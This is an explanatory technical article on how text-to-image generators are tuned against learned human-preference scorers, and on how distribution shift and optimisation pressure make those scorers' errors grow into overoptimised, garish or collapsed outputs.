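# Distribution shift between the images people rated and the outputs of a preference-tuned image generator

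## How image generators are tuned on human preferences

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on very large collections of captioned images, which teaches it what pictures with a given caption tend to look like. This doesn't teach it which of two plausible pictures a person would prefer, and its pictures have common faults such as mangled limbs, the wrong number of objects, or a style the user didn't request. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, which pushes the generator towards images that people like.

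People are too slow to look at every image that such training produces, so researchers usually substitute a scorer, also known as a reward model. This second network takes an image and its prompt and returns a number meant to predict human preference. Researchers fit the scorer to comparisons that annotators made between existing images, then use it in place of the annotators while they tune the generator. The tuned generator may produce images quite unlike the ones the annotators compared, and the scorer may be wrong about them. This difference between the images a scorer learned from and the images it has to score is called distribution shift.

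### From noise to picture

The image generators covered here are diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models. To train a diffusion model, developers take real images, add random noise in many small steps until only noise is left, and train a network to reverse the steps. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and at each step draws a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution whose centre the network predicts from $x_t$ and the prompt $c$. The finished image is $x_0$.

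A flow-matching model is trained on mixtures of images and noise that lie on straight lines between the two. It learns the velocity, which is the direction from the image to the noise, and the sampler follows that direction backwards in small steps. Ordinary sampling is random only in the choice of starting noise, which matters for the reinforcement-learning methods below. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, takes 40 steps by default.

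### Fitting a scorer to human choices

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an early scorer of this kind, and their method is still a good guide to how scorers work. They took prompts written by real users, with four to nine generated images for each, and had annotators rank each set from best to worst. Two months of annotation produced rankings for 8,878 prompts, or 136,892 preference pairs (two images for one prompt, with a human label for the better one).

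To get from pairs to a number, they used a loss that goes back to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The model assumes that each image has a hidden score $r(x, c)$, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one image to the other:

$$P(x^+ \text{ preferred to } x^-) = \sigma\big(r(x^+, c) - r(x^-, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

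Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choices people really made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x^+, c) - r(x^-, c)\big)$$

Here $x^+$ is the preferred image and $x^-$ the rejected one. If the network gives both the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that the annotator prefers $x^+$, and the loss is 0.69. If $x^+$ scores 1 higher, the predicted chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 3 higher, the chance is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If $x^-$ scores 3 higher instead, the loss is about 3.05, so the correction is strongest when the network scores the rejected image far above the preferred one.

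This loss depends only on differences between the scores of images for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every image for one prompt would not change the loss, so a score has no absolute meaning. The loss also contains no term for images that are missing from the pairs. The network still scores those images, but only by extrapolating from the images people compared.

ImageReward picked the same image as the human in 65.1% of comparisons on 466 held-out prompts. Guessing would score 50%, and the CLIP score, a general measure of how well an image matches a text, reached 54.8%. Xu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time on a separate sample, so ImageReward did about as well as a second annotator would have on images from the same source as its training data. The model also overfit easily, and the team got its best accuracy by freezing 70% of the layers of the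 pretrained network it was built on.

### What tuning optimises

With a scorer in hand, the obvious goal is a generator whose images get the highest average score. Pursued without limit, this can pull the generator a long way from the pretrained model, which is where its skill at making coherent pictures comes from. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(x, c)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

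The first term is the expected score of images from the tuned generator $p_\theta$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which is based on the average of $\log(p_\theta(x \mid c) / p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c))$ over the tuned generator's images. This average, the KL divergence, is zero when the tuned generator matches the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the untuned copy, and grows as the two models become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

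This objective has an exact solution, which Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, write down for a general reward:

$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c) \, \exp\big(r(x, c)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal tuned generator is the reference model with the probability of every image reweighted by its score. If image A outscores image B by $\beta$, the odds of A against B go up by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. If the gap is $5\beta$, the factor is about 148. An image that the reference model would almost never make can therefore become common if its score is high enough. $\beta$ has to suit the scorer, since scorers use very different scales. PickScore, another scorer that learned from human comparisons, gives values around 22 in some papers, while HPS-v2.1, also built on human ratings, gives values around 0.3.

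### Three routes to a tuned generator

**Policy-gradient reinforcement learning.** Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated denoising as a chain of decisions. At each step the model sees the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its decision is the next, cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the scorer returns its number. Nobody can easily compute the probability that a diffusion model arrives at one particular picture, but every single step is a draw from a known Gaussian, and that probability is simple. Write $\pi_t$ for the probability that the current generator gives to the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$. Their method, DDPO, then uses the gradient

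$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0, c)\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_t\Big]$$

DDPO draws images from the current generator, scores them, and makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The scorer can be a black box because the method uses only its output. In one experiment, the scorer was an aesthetics predictor that others had fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The top-rated images in that data were mostly artworks. After tuning with DDPO, a generator that had made naturalistic animal pictures made artistic drawings instead. Black and colleagues did not study overoptimisation, but named it as an important problem for later work.

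*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea with ImageReward as the scorer and added the KL penalty. The divergence between the tuned and untuned models' finished images has no closed form, so the paper penalised an upper bound on it, the sum of the divergences at each denoising step. It also compared this method with supervised tuning on a fixed set of images from the untuned model. Supervised tuning can only imitate good examples from that set, whereas reinforcement learning optimises for a new distribution that "can have much different support", meaning it may include images outside the untuned model's range.

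Most later work uses a variant that came from language models, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Two teams brought it to image generation in May 2025: Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*. For each prompt the generator draws a group of $G$ images, and GRPO compares each image's score $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

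An image's advantage is its score minus the mean score of the images generated from the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. Training makes the steps that produced images with a positive advantage more likely and those that produced images with a negative advantage less likely. If four images score 21, 22, 22 and 23, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 21.99, 22, 22 and 22.01 give exactly the same advantages. This normalisation keeps training steady across prompts and scorers, but a score difference too small for any viewer to notice can affect training as much as a large one.

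The advantage then goes into a clipped objective, which training maximises on average over all images in the group and all their denoising steps. For image $i$ at step $t$ it is

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_t^i \hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t^i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \| p_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_t^i$ is the probability of a denoising step under the current generator, divided by its probability under the slightly older version that produced the image. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1, which keeps each update small. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, and only the KL term penalizes moving away from the starting generator.

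These methods can't be applied directly to a flow-matching model, because its sampler is deterministic and so has no random choices to make more or less likely. Both teams replaced the deterministic path with a random one, and Liu and colleagues prove that theirs keeps the same distribution of images at every step. They also found that 10 denoising steps were enough during training, which made training more than four times faster, and they kept the full 40 steps for final use.

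Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore raised its average score on test prompts from 21.72 to 23.31 with the KL penalty and to 23.41 without it. Despite the similar scores, the outputs without the penalty converged on one style, and different starting noise gave almost identical pictures. The automatic quality metrics did not fall, which the researchers thought was probably because those metrics overlap with PickScore. Xue and colleagues saw little difference in performance without the penalty and left it out by default. The two reports are compatible if "performance" means a score, because a score for single images doesn't measure how similar the images are to each other.

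The method spread fast. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on it since mid-2025. *AdaGRPO* (2026) still starts from the same group-normalised advantage and KL-penalised objective.

**Backpropagation through the scorer.** Because a scorer is itself a neural network, one can compute how each pixel should change to raise the score and use that gradient to update the generator's weights. This gives far more information per image than the score alone. Fan and colleagues avoided this method because running gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. ReFL, the tuning method that Xu and colleagues published with ImageReward, backpropagates through only one step. They had noticed that ImageReward could tell good generations from bad ones after about 30 of 40 steps. ReFL therefore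 runs the early steps without tracking gradients, stops at a random point among the last ten, predicts the finished picture directly from there, scores it and backpropagates through that one prediction. Training was unstable when it used only the very last step. An additional loss on ordinary captioned images guards against overfitting to the scorer. DRaFT, from the 2023 paper *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, also backpropagates through the scorer.

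Diffusion-DPO trains the generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate scorer, by raising the relative likelihood of the preferred image in each pair. In its usual form, it uses a fixed set of pairs and generates no new images during training.

Xue and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with HPS-v2.1 as the target. The untuned model scored 0.239. Direct training on pairs reached 0.241, DDPO 0.297, ReFL 0.357 and their own GRPO method 0.365. Because HPS-v2.1 was also the training target, these results show how far each method can raise the score, not whether people would like the images better. Generators trained on HPS-v2.1 alone tended to produce unnatural, "oily" pictures. On FLUX, a stronger generator, this training raised the HPS-v2.1 score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered GenEval, a test of whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour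 and position, from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding the CLIP score as a second target brought GenEval up to 0.687. On the older Stable Diffusion v1.4, however, training on HPS-v2.1 alone improved GenEval from 0.421 to 0.521, so raising the target score does not always lower other scores.

### New images, old judgments

Researchers call most of these methods "online", which can easily mislead because no person has to be involved. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for methods in which the generator generates its own training images and gets their rewards from a predefined reward model or from itself. It is clearer to say "online generation" when a frozen scorer rates the new images, and to reserve "online human feedback" for the much rarer case in which people judge the current generator's images during tuning.

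A frozen scorer is a fixed function of labels that people gave earlier. Querying it on groups of images for more than 10,000 prompts, as Xue and colleagues did during tuning, provides a lot of information about that function but nothing new about what people prefer. Fan and colleagues present the scorer's ability to evaluate images beyond the fixed dataset as a crucial strength of online training, but its scores for those images still depend on the earlier labels. Xu and colleagues had people rank images from the finished ReFL model, which beat the untuned one in 58.8% of comparisons on real users' prompts. This is good evidence that tuning helped, but the rankings were collected after training and didn't correct the scorer.

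Tuning changes the images the generator produces, but the human labels still cover only the images that annotators compared. Tuning rewards any image that the scorer rates highly, including images unlike any in that set, and nobody has checked whether people prefer the high-scoring images of this kind.

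## Which images annotators rated, and when outputs leave that range

Four datasets of human comparisons recur in work on tuned image generators, and they cover quite different images. One is the ImageReward data. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected another and used it to train PickScore. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) built HPDv2 for its scorer, HPSv2, and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) extended HPDv2 into HPDv3.

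| Dataset | Source of the images | Source of the prompts | Labelled comparisons | Images in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Stable Diffusion | DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and images | 136,892 | Same generator family |
| Pick-a-Pic, first version | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL variants | Users of a web app | 583,747 for training | One generator or two |
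| HPDv2 | CogView2, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, photographs; five more generators in the test set only | Captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs; DiffusionDB prompts that ChatGPT rewrote | 798,090 | Always two different sources |
| HPDv3 | 16 models, among them FLUX.1 dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium; the commercial generator Midjourney; photographs | HPDv2, photo captions, Midjourney users and JourneyDB, a database of user prompts | 1.17 million | Mostly two sources; one generator in the Midjourney part |

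### What the annotators saw

Xu and colleagues had annotators rate images already stored in DiffusionDB rather than generating new ones. They chose 10,000 of its 1.8 million prompts, aiming for variety, but prompts about people and art make up about 65% of those with valid rankings. Annotators marked a body problem, such as distorted or missing limbs, in about 21% of the images.

In the Pick-a-Pic app, users wrote a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, so the preferred image was compared again. The app also varied the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the sampler follows the prompt. Some pairs therefore differ only in their guidance scale and starting noise, while others come from two different models. A later version, Pick-a-Pic v2, has 851,293 pairs across 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO*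 (2026), a paper on tuning generators that need only a few denoising steps.

These totals overstate the coverage. Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct prompts occur more than 50 times each and together account for 34.9% of its examples. Kirstain and colleagues gave examples with frequent prompts less weight in training, which limits the effect of the repetition but doesn't add variety.

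For HPDv2's training set, one annotator ranked four images for each of 107,515 prompts, which gives six pairs per prompt and 645,090 in all. Ten annotators each ranked the 400 groups of images in the test set, which adds 153,000 comparisons. (The abstract gives 433,760 as the number of image pairs, but the totals in the rest of the paper show that it is the number of images.) About 15% of DiffusionDB's prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% contain "artstation", an art website, so Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove such style words and write one clear sentence per prompt. A scorer trained on HPDv2 has therefore learned mostly from plain sentences, whereas ImageReward was trained on prompts as users typed them.

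HPDv3 adds images from newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs. It also includes sets of four Midjourney images, each set generated from one prompt, with the user's choice. The scorer HPSv3 was trained on 1.52 million pairs, including 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward as well as pairs from HPDv3. The rated range, meaning the kinds of image and pair that occur often enough in the training data for a scorer to have learned from them, therefore depends on all the data used to train that scorer.

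### A ratio of two distributions

Write $\mu(x \mid c)$ for the distribution of rated images for prompt $c$, and $p(x \mid c)$ for that of the tuned generator's images. Most tuning prompts never occur in the dataset, so $\mu(x \mid c)$ has to mean the images that the same collection process would have produced for that prompt. The shift at image $x$ is the ratio

$$w(x, c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{\mu(x \mid c)}$$

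If $w = 1$ everywhere, there is no shift. If $w = 50$ for some kind of image, the tuned generator makes that kind 50 times as often as it occurs among the rated images.

The ratio matters because it links a scorer's accuracy on old images to its accuracy on new ones. Scores mean something only in comparison, so errors belong to pairs. Let $e(x, x', c)$ be 1 if the scorer prefers the image that people like less, and 0 otherwise. Let $\mu_2$ and $p_2$ be the distributions of rated pairs and of pairs from the tuned generator. For any prompt,

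$$\mathbb{E}_{p_2}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_2}\!\left[\frac{p_2(x, x' \mid c)}{\mu_2(x, x' \mid c)}\, e(x, x', c)\right]$$

provided that every pair the tuned generator can produce has some probability under $\mu_2$. The error rate on held-out pairs from the dataset is the same average with the ratio set to 1.

A scorer's error rate on held-out pairs can be far lower than its error rate on the tuned generator's outputs. Suppose that 99% of the rated pairs show ordinary pictures and 1% show very glossy ones. The scorer gets 30% of the ordinary pairs wrong and 60% of the glossy ones, so its held-out error rate is 30.3%. Tuning then shifts the generator's output until 80% of its pairs are glossy. The scorer's error rate on each kind of pair stays the same, but its overall error rate rises to $0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 54\%$, which is worse than guessing. The held-out test would be unlikely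 to reveal this problem in advance, because even a scorer that got every glossy pair wrong would have a held-out error rate of only 30.7%.

The ratio alone doesn't show whether the scorer had enough examples to learn from, because that also depends on the number of labels. Among ImageReward's 136,892 pairs, a kind of pair with a one-in-a-thousand probability should appear about 137 times, while a one-in-a-million kind would most likely not appear at all. There is no sharp cutoff between the two. A few dozen examples may be enough if the new kind resembles a common one, but far too few if it doesn't.

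So a generator can shift far without leaving the rated range. If one common style makes up 5% of the rated images and the tuned generator produces only that style, $w$ is 20 for that style, but the scorer was still trained on many examples of it.

The probability of a single image under either distribution is hard to compute, but a classifier trained to tell rated images from the tuned generator's can estimate the ratio. With equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier's odds that an image came from the tuned generator equal $w$, so a 90% chance means a ratio of 9. Such a classifier would pick up any difference between the two sets, including image resolution, whether or not people care about it.

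### Where the shift comes from

Tuning is only one reason why a scorer may face unfamiliar images. The ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{p(x \mid c)}{\mu(x \mid c)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}{\mu(x \mid c)} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}$$

The first factor on the right compares the untuned reference model with the dataset, and the second compares the tuned generator with the reference model.

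The factor $p/p_{\text{ref}}$ equals 1 before tuning starts. For the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective, it depends on the score alone. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a single image has the highest score, this solution puts all its probability on that image as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ approaches zero. The paper also describes how training leads there. Once the generator moves slightly towards high-scoring images, it samples more of them. The KL penalty acts only through images that the generator still samples, so it cannot bring back kinds of image that have dropped out. Liu and colleagues argue that training also moves the generator into regions that the reference model covers poorly. Those regions need not be the ones that annotators covered poorly, because $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu$ can differ widely.

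When the base generator is newer than the rated images, the factor $p_{\text{ref}}/\mu$ can be far from 1 before any tuning. The Flow-GRPO experiments used PickScore to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model that doesn't appear in the Pick-a-Pic data, so PickScore was scoring a new generator's images from the first step. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that old preference data may stop being effective when developers move to a newer model, for example from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.0. The paper uses this concern to motivate its method and doesn't test it separately, but the worry is plausible. The KL penalty can't help here, since it limits only $p/p_{\text{ref}}$. Even an infinitely strong penalty would only keep the generator at the reference model, leaving the gap between that model and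 the dataset unchanged. Checking the scorer on the reference model's images before tuning would show how much of the problem existed from the start.

The type of comparison can change even when the images don't. In HPDv2, the two images in a pair always come from different sources, while GRPO compares siblings, meaning images that one generator made from the same prompt. If every pair in a dataset contained one image from a strong generator, A, and one from a weak generator, B, a scorer that gave every image from A a 1 and every image from B a 0 might agree with annotators 90% of the time. But it would give four siblings from A a 1 each, so its scores would provide no guidance, even though all four images are typical of the dataset.

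Ranking siblings, which come from the same model, is a different task from ranking images from different generators. In the HPDv2 test set, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wu and colleagues found that annotators generally agreed less when the models were similar in quality. Many sibling pairs are therefore probably hard to rank, and HPSv2's accuracy of 83.3% on cross-generator pairs is a poor guide to how well it ranks them. In HPSv3's training mix, the Midjourney and ImageReward parts supply 270,000 pairs from a single generator or generator family, about 18% of the total, and Pick-a-Pic supplies an unknown number more. *HPSv3++* (2026) collects its new labels entirely on siblings, partly because the two tasks differ.

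### Errors inside the rated range

Even without distribution shift, a scorer makes mistakes on the kinds of images it was trained on. On held-out Pick-a-Pic prompts, with images from the same app, generators and users as its training data, PickScore got 70.5% of the available points. Human experts who hadn't written the prompts got 68.0%, and random choice got 56.8% because a missed tie still earned half a point.

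Some of that loss is due to differences in taste, which no scorer can predict from the image and prompt alone. The rest depends on the network and the number of labels. When Ma and colleagues trained two networks on the same images under the same conditions, the one built on CLIP reached 63.5% accuracy on HPDv3 and the one built on a vision-language model with seven billion parameters reached 76.9%. For ImageReward, increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.1%.

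A better network or more labels collected the same way can reduce errors on images within the rated range, but the extra labels do little for images that the original collection process would almost never have produced. The error rate on held-out pairs from the original data is the baseline, and only errors above it on new pairs can come from a shift. Even those extra errors may occur because the new pairs are harder to judge, for people as well as for the scorer.

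### Changed images and changed standards

So far, only the distribution of images has changed, from $\mu$ to $p$. The probability that people prefer one given image to another can change too. People may tire of a look that once impressed them, or a developer may care about a different group of users. The scorer would then be wrong about old images as well as new ones.

Instructions to annotators also shape the standard. Xu and colleagues told their annotators that realistic depiction and harmlessness matter more than a close match to the prompt in most cases. The HPDv3 guideline lists detail, artistry and aesthetics among the criteria, and warns against judging only by how well the image matches the text. Pick-a-Pic's users had no such rules and were judging images they had requested themselves. The three groups could reasonably choose differently between an elegant image that ignores half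 the prompt and a plain one that follows it.

Accuracy across datasets is hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues trained the HPSv3 network on Pick-a-Pic alone and got 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic's test set but 61.0% on ImageReward's. The two sets differ in their images, prompts, annotators and instructions, so the drop can't be attributed to the images alone. A cleaner test would be to have current annotators judge a sample of the old pairs again. If their choices match the old labels and the scorer still fails on new images, the images are the more likely cause, whereas different choices would mean that the annotators' standard has changed.

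### Three hard cases

An over-saturated image may still fall within the range that annotators rated, because Pick-a-Pic contains pictures made at many guidance scales, and strong guidance tends to give vivid, high-contrast colours. Users usually preferred a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3, so a scorer could reasonably learn that stronger colour is better, up to the strongest colour that occurs often in the data. Past that point it is extrapolating, and if its scores keep rising while people dislike the pictures, the error comes from distribution shift. If annotators saw many garish pictures and rejected them, but the scorer still rates such pictures highly, the error is in-range. The picture looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires counting similar pictures in the training data. When Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select images over several rounds of refinement, the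 results were over-saturated, but that alone doesn't show which kind of error was responsible.

A new generator may produce images better than any the annotators saw. Ma and colleagues added good photographs to HPDv3 because earlier datasets had nothing to mark the upper limit of quality. (HPDv2 has photographs from COCO, which they class as low quality.) But a photograph can't mark that limit for a painting of a dragon. The scorer may well still rank images above the rated range correctly against older ones. For example, ImageReward's annotators saw many distorted bodies, and a scorer that has learned to mark these down can give a higher score to a new picture without them. Ranking two excellent images made from the same prompt is harder. If neither has any of the faults the scorer learned to detect, the ranking may depend on something incidental.

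**A familiar image under an unfamiliar prompt.** A photograph of a red bicycle in front of a wall would fit easily among HPDv2's images. Now let the prompt be "a logo for a bicycle shop". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts overlook logos and graphic design, which have their own criteria. The scorer takes the image and the prompt together, so this combination is unfamiliar even though the picture isn't. The ratio $w$ compares images for a given prompt and can miss this entirely. If $m(c)$ is the distribution of prompts in the dataset and $q(c)$ that of the prompts used in tuning, the full ratio is

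$$\frac{q(c)\,p(x \mid c)}{m(c)\,\mu(x \mid c)}$$

A team that tunes on logo prompts makes $q/m$ very large for those prompts, even if $p$ and $\mu$ are identical.

### Why distance is not error

A scorer may still be right about images far from its training data, though that distance is a reason to check it. ImageReward learned only from Stable Diffusion's images and was 65.1% accurate on test images of that kind. Wu and colleagues measured a higher accuracy, 74.0%, on the less familiar images in HPDv2, which has images from nine generators of several designs and some photographs.

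The likely reason is that HPDv2's pairs are easier. Two annotators agreed 78.1% of the time there, against 65.3% on the ImageReward data. ImageReward's accuracy was about equal to the annotators' agreement rate on its own data but about four points below it on HPDv2, so the shift may have slightly hurt the scorer even though its raw accuracy rose. To measure that effect, one should keep the test pairs fixed and change the scorer's training data, as Ma and colleagues' experiments roughly do. Their network got 80.5% on HPDv2 after training on ImageReward's data and 82.3% after training on HPDv2 itself. On Pick-a-Pic, it got 64.4% after training on ImageReward's data and 70.6% after training on Pick-a-Pic. Accuracy was therefore about two points lower on HPDv2 and six points lower on Pick-a-Pic when the network had trained on ImageReward's data, although the training sets also differ in size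 and labelling rules.

Some errors on images far from the rated ones are harmless. If the reward model overrates every image for a prompt by the same amount, GRPO's advantages don't change. The reward model can also misjudge images close to the rated ones. A sixth finger changes little of a picture and barely moves it by most measures of distance, but a person who notices it may reject the image at once.

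To show that a scorer fails on a tuned generator's images, researchers need new human judgments. Several people have to compare the same pairs of those images, so that researchers can check whether the scorer disagrees with people more often than they disagree with each other.

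## Why a scorer's errors grow as a generator is tuned against it

A scorer that overrates one kind of picture does little harm while the generator seldom makes that kind. Tuning makes the generator produce more of the pictures that score highly, including overrated ones, so the scorer's average error rises even if the scorer is frozen.

### The best generator for a flawed scorer

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The reference model gives an image $x$ the probability $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$, the tuned generator gives it $p(x)$, and its score is $r(x)$. The KL-penalised objective is then

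$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Both sums run over the same images, so they fit under one logarithm:

$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper probability distribution, and the objective takes a simple form:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

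The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every generator. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $p = p^*$, so the best generator under this objective is $p^*$, the solution that Uehara and colleagues give.

Nothing in this derivation requires the score to be right. Let $v(x)$ be the value that people would give the image, on the scorer's scale, and let $e(x) = r(x) - v(x)$ be the scorer's error. Then

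$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{v(x)/\beta}\, e^{e(x)/\beta}$$

Without the last factor, this is the generator that tuning on people's true preferences would produce. The last factor gives overrated images more weight. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies an image's weight by 7.4 for an overestimate of 0.2 and by 55 for an overestimate of 0.4. An error shared by every image for a prompt cancels out, as in GRPO.

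He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, illustrate the same result with two images that the reference model makes equally often. If the scorer ranks the worse one higher, the tuned generator will make the worse one more often. A scorer that ranks them correctly can still do damage by exaggerating the gap between them, although He, Ye and colleagues argue that a correct ranking makes the score reliable and harmless. If the better image should score $\beta$ higher but the scorer puts it $5\beta$ higher, tuning multiplies the odds in its favour by 148 instead of 2.7. The other image then almost disappears from the output, even though people liked it nearly as much.

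### Ordinary pictures and garish ones

Suppose that an untuned generator makes ordinary pictures 99% of the time and garish ones 1% of the time. Ordinary pictures have a true value of 0 and a score of 0. People dislike the garish ones, which have a true value of −1, but the scorer gives them +1. After tuning, the garish share is

$$g = \frac{0.01\, e^{1/\beta}}{0.99 + 0.01\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

The last two columns of the table describe pairs drawn at random from the generator's own output. A mixed pair has one picture of each kind, so the scorer always gets it wrong. For the accuracy column, we also assume that pictures of the same kind differ slightly, but not enough to affect the shares, and that the scorer orders 70% of such pairs correctly.

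| | Garish share | Average score | Average true value | Mixed pairs | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 | 2% | 68.6% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 2.7% | 0.03 | −0.03 | 5.2% | 66.4% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 48% | 36.4% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.6% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.9% | 69.4% |

At $\beta = 1$, the scorer's mistake has little effect on the output. The garish share reaches one half at $\beta \approx 0.22$, and by $\beta = 0.1$ almost no ordinary pictures remain. Tuning on the true values at $\beta = 0.2$ would have reduced the garish share from 1% to less than 0.01%.

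The accuracy column can mislead anyone who checks a scorer after tuning. Midway through the collapse, the scorer does worse than chance on pairs of the generator's pictures. Once the collapse is complete, its accuracy is slightly higher than before tuning, because hardly any pairs still contain both an ordinary picture and a garish one, so the test no longer reveals the error that ruined the generator. To find that error, testers have to compare the tuned generator's pictures with the reference model's. At $\beta = 0.1$, nearly 99% of these pairs contain one ordinary and one garish picture, and the scorer gets about 1% of all the pairs right.

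He and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on a made-up distribution and saw a similar dependence on $\beta$. The scores failed to rise when $\beta$ was large, and the model collapsed onto a few kinds of output when it was small. Values of $\beta$ don't carry over from one generator to another, though, partly because real training stops well short of the ideal solution. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) tuned two generators on PickScore with a KL penalty. Stable Diffusion XL gave good pictures at a penalty weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

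### Overrated pictures and worse pictures

The example has a scorer that is exactly backwards about garish pictures. For a general scorer, write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the strength of the tuning. For any property $f$ of an image, its average over the ideal tuned generator's output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$$

The covariance is positive when $f$ and the score tend to rise together, and here it covers only the images that the generator makes at that value of $\lambda$. Setting $f$ to the error and then to the true value gives

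$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}[e] = \mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Cov}(v, e), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}[v] = \mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Cov}(v, e)$$

If the errors are unrelated to true value, $\mathrm{Cov}(v, e)$ is zero, and the average true value and the average error both rise. The pictures get better even as the scorer increasingly overrates them. So a growing error doesn't by itself mean overoptimisation, in which people come to like the pictures less while the score goes up. Quality falls only when $\mathrm{Cov}(v, e)$ is below $-\mathrm{Var}(v)$, so that the higher-scoring images among the generator's current outputs tend to be worse.

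This condition may fail at the start of tuning and hold later. Early on, the pictures differ in ways that people and the scorer rate similarly, such as whether hands are mangled. Once tuning has removed most of the mangled hands, the scorer's tendency to overrate strong colour may account for most of the remaining differences in score. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a run that roughly fits this pattern in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They tuned a generator on the CLIP score alone and tracked other scorers as well. After 200 steps, the CLIP score was up 3.40% and HPS, a scorer of human preference, had barely moved (−0.08%). After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.27% and HPS was down 2.78%. HPS is only a stand-in for people here, but nearly all of its drop came in the second 200 steps.

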